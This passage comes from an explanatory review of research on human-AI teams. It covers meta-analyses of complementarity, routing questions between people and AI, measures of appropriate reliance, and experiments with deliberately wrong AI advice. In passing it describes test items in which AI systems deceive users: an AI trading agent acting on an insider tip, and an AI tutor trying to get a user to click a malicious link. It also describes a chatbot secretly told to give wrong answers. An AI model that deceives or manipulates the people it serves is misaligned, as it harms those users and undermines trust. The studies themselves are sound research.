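| Experiments with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Across all experiments, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. The results were only about 2.4 times as likely under models in which feedback made a difference as under models in which it didn't. The evidence was much stronger among experiments where the AI explained its answers, with a ratio of 21. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback whether the AI is reliable.

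This idea is plausible, but the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on just 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. At least 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback come from one paper by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. The reanalysis also reports 172 effect sizes with explanations, while the original review reports 142 from the same data.

A more basic problem is that no experiment among the 74 papers gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between different experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks or participants. When Berger and colleagues added each of the original review's other factors to the model, the direction of the effect stayed the same, but they still describe their results as correlational.

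The estimates could also be too low, because most experiments reported only average performance over all questions, including the early ones, when people had not yet had time to learn. In three datasets that recorded each answer, people learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had useful information about when it was right.

Even if feedback works, it may be hard to provide outside an experiment. Nearly all the feedback in these experiments came after every question, but a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a scan that looked clear really was.

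### The conflict over explanations

The three analyses give different answers on whether an AI should explain its advice:

- In the 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference. Complementarity averaged −0.25 with them and −0.21 without.
- In the 2026 analysis, augmentation was higher when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).
- In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, experiments with explanations had positive complementarity when people got feedback and negative complementarity when they didn't.

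The results conflict partly because the 2026 result concerns augmentation and the reanalysis concerns complementarity. Explanations can improve augmentation without making complementarity positive. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Suppose an AI is right on 80 questions in 100 and people who reject its wrong advice always find the correct answer. At these rates, explanations would raise the team's score from about 64 to 67, which is still 13 points below the AI's score alone.

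The explanations have probably changed too. A generative AI can give its reasons in ordinary language, while older systems often highlighted the words or parts of an image that influenced a prediction. None of the three analyses settles the question, because each compares experiments that differ in other ways. An experiment that randomly assigned people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither would be a much better test.

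### What an average can tell someone about one deployment

Suppose a hospital is thinking of giving its doctors an AI system. The 2024 confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07 describes the average over many experiments, and the result at this hospital could lie far outside it. The review estimates that true complementarity varies between effect sizes with a variance of 1.19, which is a standard deviation of about 1.09. Adding the uncertainty in the average itself (a standard error of about 0.08) gives a range for a new case:

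−0.23 ± 1.96 × √(1.19 + 0.08²) ≈ −2.4 to +1.9

This range runs from a very large loss to a very large gain. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of new cases would have positive complementarity. The data fit this estimate fairly well, since 44% of the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy were positive. The same calculation for augmentation gives a range of about −0.6 to +1.9, with 84% of cases above zero. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident, though not certain, that the AI would help its doctors.

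Knowing which partner is stronger helps a little in predicting whether a team will outperform both. Where the AI was better alone, the review's figures imply that the team would still do so in about a third of cases. A hospital whose AI outperforms its doctors should therefore expect the team to do worse than the AI, but to find out, it would need to test the doctors alone, the AI alone and the two together on its own cases.

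The hospital would also differ from the experiments in ways this range doesn't cover. According to Berger and colleagues, all 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online experiments, and 332 came from studies with a single session, whereas doctors would use the system on real patients for months. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates don't establish how learning or people's skills change over a longer period. A hospital would also value a gain in speed very differently from a gain of the same g in accuracy.

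Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of an early draft of the 2024 paper objected that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to catch rare, serious mistakes, which average performance doesn't capture. Suppose an AI alone makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, one of which does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors. A team makes 60 errors, all ordinary. The team is less accurate, so it fails the test of complementarity, but the AI alone does about 17 times as much harm. In reply, Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that such cases were important and added a proposal for measures that weight each kind of error by its expected harm.

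## Combining human and AI judgements on the same questions

In most of the experiments behind these averages, people saw an AI's advice and then made the decision themselves. Another approach is to have the person and the AI answer separately, then use a rule to choose between their answers. Researchers call this routing, deferral or hybridisation. The simplest rule is to use the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, and the person's answer otherwise.

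Routing keeps the person's answer independent of the AI's, but the routing rule has to predict which of the two is right. When people see AI help before they answer, they decide for themselves whether to rely on it, and it may lead them to abandon a correct answer. Researchers can also combine the two methods by sending people only the questions on which the AI is unsure and giving them AI help with those.

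### Why the errors have to differ

Routing each question to either the person or the AI can't improve accuracy much if both get the same questions wrong, because neither has a correct answer to select. Showing the person the AI's advice has the same limit, since a person who rejects the wrong advice would still answer incorrectly.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much human and AI judgements overlap. People and neural networks identified objects in 4,800 images, many blurred by visual noise. A statistical model then estimated the correlation between any two judges' confidence. It was about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, but only about 0.4 for a person and a network.

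The model also shows what a lower correlation is worth. For two equally accurate judges with correlation ρ,

combined signal = single signal × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

where the signal is how far the correct label stands out from the noise. If ρ is 1, the second judge adds nothing. At 0.7 the signal grows by about 8%, and at 0.4 by about 20%. A person and a network therefore usually did better together than two people or two networks did.

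Even when two partners make different errors, combining their judgements may not help if one partner is too weak. A person paired with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, did not always outperform a pair of people.

### What confidence alone cannot guarantee

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that following whichever partner is more confident can fail badly, even when both partners are calibrated. A partner is calibrated if, for example, the answer is yes in 80% of the cases where they give a probability of 80%.

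Suppose a doctor and an AI estimate the probability that each of 100 patients has a disease:

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor estimates an 80% chance of disease for 50 patients, of whom 40 have it, and a 40% chance for the other 50, of whom 20 have it. The AI's estimates split the same way, but not always for the same patients. If each diagnoses the disease whenever the estimate is above 50%, each gets 70 patients right. A team that follows the more confident partner gets only 60 right, because it diagnoses the disease in all 20 patients on whom the two disagree, and none of them has it. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result.

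The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the partners' probabilities into a yes or a no. If such a rule never does worse than the less accurate partner, it must always follow the same partner, except when the other is completely certain. This exception exists because a calibrated estimate of 100% is always right, while a calibrated estimate of 95% may be wrong in most cases where the other partner disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one partner could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

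This worst-case result shows that every such rule fails in some situation, but not that it fails often. A team can also avoid the failure by learning from past cases. In the example, anyone who had noticed that disagreement always meant no disease would get 80 patients right. Independent errors would help too, but nobody can guarantee that a person's errors are independent of an AI's. A routing rule therefore needs data that includes the person's answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer for the same questions.

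### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected such data at Google DeepMind for *Human-AI Complementarity*. An AI and 475 people recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate, and trained fact-checkers supplied the answer key. The AI searched the web for evidence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

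The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes among the people who rated each sentence were right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority votes, which is still below the AI.)

The researchers then used the people's majority vote wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. This applied to 280 sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. The switch produced about 30 more correct answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Each sentence had about 5.5 human ratings, so each additional correct answer took roughly 50 ratings.

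The next experiment compared nine kinds of AI help with no help, using a separate group of people for each. On the 280 sentences, only one kind clearly improved individual accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It showed people the AI's search results and selected quotations from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, people with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help.

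Also showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In a further round, majority votes from people who saw only the evidence were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using their votes for these sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, 3.6 percentage points above the AI alone. This is one of the clearest cases of complementarity where the AI is better than people at the task.

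The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI. The round that produced 91.3% was open to previous participants, so some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice.

A later round supports this suspicion. People's individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and routing to these practised people gave an accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Help that is useful to beginners may therefore become useless or harmful once they have had practice.

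### Routing across many kinds of question

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether the result holds more widely. They gathered 1,886 questions from nine sources, including science questions, long stories, factual searches and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered the questions, as did 420 people working without help. The researchers left out one source on which the AI scored 98.3%, used part of the remaining questions to set the routing thresholds, and measured the results on the other 952.

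The AI scored 68.9% on these, people's majority votes 49.9%, and the best routing rules 69.3%. The 0.4-point gain over the AI alone is about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so it can't distinguish a small gain from none. Perfect routing could have added only 8.9 points, the share of questions that people got right and the AI got wrong.

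The safety study by Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement from combining judgements. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous task or whether an AI's message was deceptive. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%, and majority votes of three unassisted people scored 62.5%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so choosing the correct judgement whenever either was right (oracle selection) would score 78.0%. Errors were also less correlated between people and an AI (0.41) than between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash (0.60), much as Steyvers and colleagues had found with images.

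Routing captured almost none of this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment of that measure, and human and AI partners. Half of these used answers from people who had AI help. On average, routing scored 0.3 points below the better partner. This average uses whichever routing rule did best on the test questions, which overstates routing's performance, but it also compares routing with whichever partner did better on each dataset, which can make the baseline too high.

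Across all 3,163 test items, choosing whichever was more consistent, Sonnet's repeated answers or the people's votes, scored 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The difference is statistically significant, but it is less than a tenth of what oracle selection would have gained.

### How accuracy can rise while corrections fall

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. In the first, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions.

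Which questions people got right changed substantially, though these totals do not show it. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the list of answers. On those that Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions.

The figures for Gemini show how overall accuracy can rise at the same time. Per 1,000 questions, they work out roughly as follows:

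| | People without help | People with Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 634 questions Gemini got right | 493 | 565 |
| Correct on the 366 questions Gemini got wrong | 132 | 80 |
| Total correct | 625 | 645 |

People gained 72 correct answers where Gemini was right and lost 52 where it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by two points, but they became less useful as a check on the AI. The number correct under oracle selection between their answers and Gemini's would fall from 766 to 714. People who copied every answer from Gemini would score 634, more than people scored without help, but would correct none of its errors. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes the same point about studies in which the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, since those people can improve just by always following it.

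One item shows how AI help can undo the benefit of routing questions to people. An AI trading agent bought shares after an insider tip, and its report to its manager mentioned the tip. The report was not deceptive according to the answer key, and all three people who judged it without help agreed. All three who saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers called it deceptive. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to pass the question to a person, but this would have corrected Sonnet's error only if the person had received no help.

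Xu and colleagues did not find such a loss. They showed people the two answers the AI rated most likely on 122 questions where its confidence was low. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The researchers interpret this as overreliance because people adopted a suggested answer 61% of the time when the AI was wrong. But unassisted people had answered only 19.3% of those questions correctly, so they had few correct answers to lose.

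Splitting questions into smaller ones failed completely on the 17 deception items in this set. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini wrote ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

### Why the three studies disagree

One possible reason is that the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in some studies than in others. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Shi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the best confidence measure reached 0.81 on a set of 191 questions but only about 0.5 on the deception tasks, where routing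 by confidence was little better than guessing. The DeepMind study doesn't report AUROC, but its AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences below the threshold and about 92% of those above it.

Good separation helps only if people also do better than the AI where it is unsure. In the DeepMind study, they did better by 11 points. On the 122 low-confidence questions in the study by Xu and colleagues, people's majority votes scored 35.2%, slightly below the AI's 37.7%. In the safety study, when Sonnet's repeated answers disagreed with one another, people did better than Sonnet on questions about cultural knowledge but not on reasoning puzzles. Sonnet was also sometimes consistently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, the router did not use 39 human corrections because Sonnet's answers were unanimous.

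Access to search explains less. The AI that helped people in the safety study could not search the web, which probably contributed to the 26-point drop in accuracy on one set of factual questions when people saw the list of answers. But help also lowered accuracy on unsafe household plans, which can be judged without a search, from 89.7% to 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the smaller questions. In the DeepMind study, the AI could search, and its wrong verdicts still misled people. The missing search tool can't be the main reason for the weak routing results either, because routing over all the test items gained no more than 0.9 points even with people who had no help.

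The safety study may not have assigned help at random, which matters only for its estimates of the effects of help. The people who received help may have differed from those who didn't. But they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, as people did in the DeepMind study when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. A less able group should have done worse on both kinds of question, so the fall in corrections is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

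The range of tasks explains the routing results best. The DeepMind study consisted entirely of factual questions, and the other two studies also found gains on theirs:

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions used to measure routing | 1,918 | 952 | 3,163 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
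| Routing without help | 89.3% | 69.3% | 67.9% |
| Gain over the AI on all questions | 1.6 points | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Gain over the AI on factual search questions | 1.6 points | 1.6 points | 4.6 points |

The last row is only suggestive, because the gain in the middle column is three questions out of 180 and the gain in the last column shrinks to 0.4 points when Gemini replaces Sonnet. People can check a fact by looking it up, which may be why they remain useful on these questions when the AI is unsure.

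Routing rules that suit one set of tasks may not suit another. Xu and colleagues noticed that people did better on simple factual searches and at recognising social manipulation, while the AI did better on technical threats and on questions that needed several steps. Shi and colleagues wrote these patterns into instructions for another AI, GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and decided whether a person or the AI should answer it. Compared with using the AI alone, this routing scored about 5 points higher on one deception dataset and about 7 points lower on cultural knowledge. Its average over the eight datasets was about a point lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

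## Measuring whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad

AI help can make people more accurate overall while they correct fewer of the AI's errors, as happened in the safety study by Shi and colleagues. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring this requires knowing what a person would have answered without the advice, so experimenters usually have participants answer each question alone, then see the advice and keep or change their answer.

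### Two rates from two answers

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, calculate two rates from this procedure:

switching rate = wrong first answers that the person changes to the AI's right answer ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

holding rate = right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

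They call the switching rate relative AI reliance and the holding rate relative self-reliance. Both leave out questions on which the person's first answer matches the AI's advice, because if she keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

Suppose the 100 questions in the earlier example are yes-or-no questions. The AI and the person, Ana, are both right on 50. Only the AI is right on 20, and only Ana on 12. After seeing the advice, Ana switches to the AI's answer on 15 of the 20 and keeps her own on 3 of the 12. Her rate of accepting good advice is therefore 0.75, her rate of rejecting bad advice is 0.25, and her final score is 50 + 15 + 3 = 68.

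Ana changed her answer on 15 of 20 questions when the advice was right and on 9 of 12 when it was wrong. She therefore accepted 75% of the right advice and rejected 25% of the wrong advice. She could have done as well by accepting advice at random 75% of the time. Whenever these two rates add up to 1, the person accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice, so it is worth adding them up before interpreting either as a separate skill.

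Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows why. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on half. Without explanations, the switching rate was 29.6% and the holding rate 71.9%. The researchers took the high holding rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two rates add up to about 100%, which means people changed their answers about three times in ten whether the advice was right or wrong, so they mostly kept their first answers.

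Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their switching rate was higher, at 38.9%, and their holding rate was about the same, at 69.5%. The two rates add up to 1.08, which suggests that they could tell right advice from wrong a little better. Even so, their final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones.

### Why agreement and trust are not enough

A simpler measure is how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's. Ana agrees on 92 questions: the 50 that both got right, the 18 that both got wrong, and the 24 on which she switched. Suppose Ben gives the same first answers as Ana but uses the advice differently:

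| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Holds firm against wrong advice | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Final answers that agree with the AI | 92 | 92 |
| Correct final answers | 68 | 78 |

Ana and Ben agree with the AI equally often, but Ben gets ten more questions right.

Splitting agreement by whether the advice was right helps, but it still counts errors the person made before seeing the advice as overreliance. Ana ends up with the AI's wrong answer on 27 of the 30 questions the AI gets wrong, an apparent overreliance rate of 90%. On 18 of the 30, she had given the same wrong answer before seeing the advice. The AI could have misled her only on the remaining 12, and it did so on nine of them, or 75%.

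Published figures for overreliance may use either count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten took the broader approach and ten used the two rates. Twenty of the 22 recruited people with no special knowledge of the task.

Asking people how much they trust the AI is even easier, but it measures their attitude rather than whether they actually rely on its advice. Someone can trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice, or distrust an adviser but follow the advice because they have nothing better. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, even though the switching rate differed by nine percentage points.

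*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. Self-reported reliance therefore accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show whether the advice they followed was right.

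### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Ana's results can look like either underreliance or overreliance. She scored 68 and the AI scored 70, so she would have done better by accepting all its advice, which looks like underreliance. But oracle selection would have scored 82, and 9 of the 14 answers she lost relative to it came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests overreliance.

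Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out this contradiction in published experiments. They resolve it by separating how often a person follows the AI from whether she follows it in the right cases. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. Ana's reliance level is 24 out of 32, or 0.75.

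They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker, who sees both answers and the question and correctly works out how likely each answer is to be right. Three scores are needed:

- B is the person's actual score.
- R is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- Rᵐ is the ideal decision-maker's score when forced to follow the AI as often as the person did.

The total loss, R − B, then splits into two parts:

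reliance loss = R − Rᵐ

discrimination loss = Rᵐ − B

Discrimination here means telling apart the cases in which the AI is right from those in which it is wrong.

Suppose the questions contain enough clues to work out who is right every time. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on 20 of the 32 disagreements and scores 82. If she must follow it on 24, she accepts four wrong answers and scores 78, as Ben did. Ana therefore loses 4 points by following the AI too often and 10 by following it in the wrong cases. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between the ideal score and the better partner's score. Here that is 82 − 70 = 12, so Ana's losses are 0.33 and 0.83.

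Now suppose the questions contain no clues about when the AI is right. The best policy is then to follow the AI every time, which scores 70 because it is right on 20 of the 32 disagreements. Following it on a random three-quarters of them scores 68 on average, the same as Ana. Her discrimination loss is now zero, and she loses 2 points by following the AI too rarely. The same answers count as overreliance when the questions contain clues and as underreliance when they don't.

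Researchers seldom know exactly what the ideal decision-maker could have worked out, so Guo and colleagues estimate a range. For the upper limit, they treat every case in the data as if its answer could be known in advance. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and check the resulting rule on cases they had set aside. Guo and colleagues found that in an earlier hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, even the ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers, because the AI was so much better than the participants. The experiment could hardly have shown complementarity, however well the participants had used the advice.

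### When nobody records a first answer

At work, people often see the AI's suggestion before they have made up their own minds. Asking them for a first answer changes this and may change how much the advice affects them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions clearly helped doctors who had not yet formed a first idea of the diagnosis, but barely helped those who had. An experiment that always asks for a first answer could therefore miss some of the influence, good or bad, that the AI would have in a clinic.

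Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. One group saw the AI's prediction together with the question, and another made its own prediction before seeing the AI's. The two groups were about equally accurate. But Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the scores an ideal decision-maker could have reached differed between the groups, so similar accuracy doesn't show that people used the advice equally well.

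When people don't record an answer before seeing advice, researchers can estimate the advice's effect by hiding it in some cases. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro did this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), with 13 family doctors in Spain who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctor saw them in only some consultations, chosen at random. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time.

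Taken alone, this figure overstates how much the doctors overrelied on the AI. Doctors who couldn't see the wrong suggestion gave the same diagnosis 38.8% of the time, presumably because the case misled them too. The AI therefore accounts for at most about 17 points of the agreement, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Comparing groups gives an average effect but, unlike the two-answer procedure, can't identify which doctors changed their minds.

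### When the AI writes prose or code

Ferrario and colleagues note that measures of reliance assume the final result is either the person's answer or the AI's. But a programmer who asks an AI for 200 lines of code may keep some, rewrite others and come up with a design that neither would have produced alone, so there is no single piece of advice to accept or reject.

Researchers can get round this by planting known faults. Suppose a researcher gives programmers AI-written code that has ten planted faults and 40 sections known to be sound. A programmer who repairs six faults and breaks two sound sections has corrected 60% of the faults and kept 95% of the sound sections. These percentages resemble the holding and switching rates, but they don't show what the programmer would have written without the AI. The researcher needs a comparison group that writes the program unaided to estimate that.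 The researcher may also need to weight the faults by the harm they could do.

Written AI advice can also be correct even though its reasoning is flawed. Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists diagnoses written by OpenAI's GPT-4, some with step-by-step reasoning, and judged the reasoning separately from the diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% of the time if it was flawed. A score based only on the diagnosis would not reflect the flawed reasoning, which could matter for later patients.

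*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. It also notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. Without one, researchers can't calculate how often people accept good advice or reject bad advice, but they can still measure how far the advice changed people's opinions.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

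An accurate AI makes too few mistakes for a short experiment to measure how people respond to them, so some researchers add mistakes on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one such experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI's help. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

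This gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, because it isn't measured against radiologists working unaided. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured the two separately. They gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. One group had no AI, and the other could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot had hidden instructions to give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer on the others.

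People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. The 39.5-point gap therefore combines a gain of about 25 points from right answers and a loss of about 14 from wrong ones. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

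When people consulted the chatbot, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But many people who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone, because it was the obvious answer. People consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it had no effect on the rest, the 14-point fall in accuracy means that people lost about 27 correct answers per 100 consultations, far fewer than the 80 wrong answers they followed.

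People also relied on the chatbot too little. They solved only 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was right, but would have solved all of them if they had always consulted and followed it. At these rates, people would do better with the chatbot than alone as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, they would solve about 67% of the puzzles, 23 points below the chatbot alone. This assumes they would treat a more reliable chatbot the same way, which they might not.

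Two further experiments brought the total to 1,372 people. A 30-second limit lowered accuracy but did not clearly change how well people told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Paying people for each correct answer and telling them how they had done improved their performance, but wrong answers from the AI still made them less accurate.

Training doctors to use AI does not fully protect them from accepting its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors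 consulted the AI.

Examiners who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The average was 84.9% for doctors given error-free recommendations and 73.3% for those given recommendations with errors in three cases. If the difference came only from those three cases, it was about 23 points on them. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from the lack of correct advice rather than from harm caused by wrong advice. It also had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

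Doctors can also underuse a good AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through similar written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

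### Interfaces meant to reduce overreliance

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice an AI's mistakes, as many designers had hoped. They used questions from an American law-school entrance test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Teams of a person and the AI did better than either alone, but explanations didn't improve the teams' results. Explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that people were relying on the AI too much.

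Guo and colleagues' reanalysis found that people followed the AI too often, but that this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss. People needed help recognising which answers were wrong, so telling them to trust the AI less would have barely improved their performance.

Newer explanations often have the same weakness. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher switching rate but a lower holding rate than those that only showed which features mattered. The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also didn't help people reject wrong advice.

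The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues seems more encouraging. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, in which any errors came from the model rather than the researchers.

| Advice from GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Radiologists' agreement with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
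| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot errors. Doctors who saw the reasoning spotted more errors than those who saw a list of five diagnoses, which may have seemed to cover every possibility. But they agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as doctors who saw a bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, on 16 cases against 15 with the bare diagnosis and 13 for the first item on the list. When the researchers looked only at cases on which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, so the better advice probably explains part of the gain.

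Showing people evidence without a verdict gives them no answer to copy, and this worked for beginners in the study by Jain and colleagues. Another approach, called "cognitive forcing", makes people think before they can accept an answer, for example by requiring them to make their own decision before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this can reduce overreliance. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures with positive results, but report that showing the AI's uncertainty made no difference.

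Asking participants for a first answer is itself a form of cognitive forcing, which complicates this finding. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments asked for one. People who use an AI without this step may rely on it more heavily than those experiments suggest.

Making people more critical of AI advice can also make them reject good advice. Jain and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues in which an AI showed its work in several steps. Showing the steps reduced blind acceptance but may have led people to rely on the AI too little.

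These interfaces also take time and effort. GPT-4's step-by-step advice to the radiologists averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the bare diagnosis. In the Spanish experiment, consultations took 10.7% longer with the AI, although the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three more often (74.6% with the AI, 62.3% without). People tend to make the effort when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, Raees and Papangelis say that people check an email to their boss more carefully than a judgement about the mood of a tweet.

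Suppose an interface makes Ana write down a reason before each final answer, which takes 30 seconds. She now holds firm on 6 of the 12 questions instead of 3, but switches to the AI's answer on 13 of the 20 instead of 15. Her overreliance falls from 75% to 50%, and her score rises from 68 to 69. Writing the reasons adds 50 minutes for one more correct answer. If the interface asked for a reason only when she and the AI disagreed, the same gain would take 16 minutes.

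## Testing what people can do after the AI is taken away

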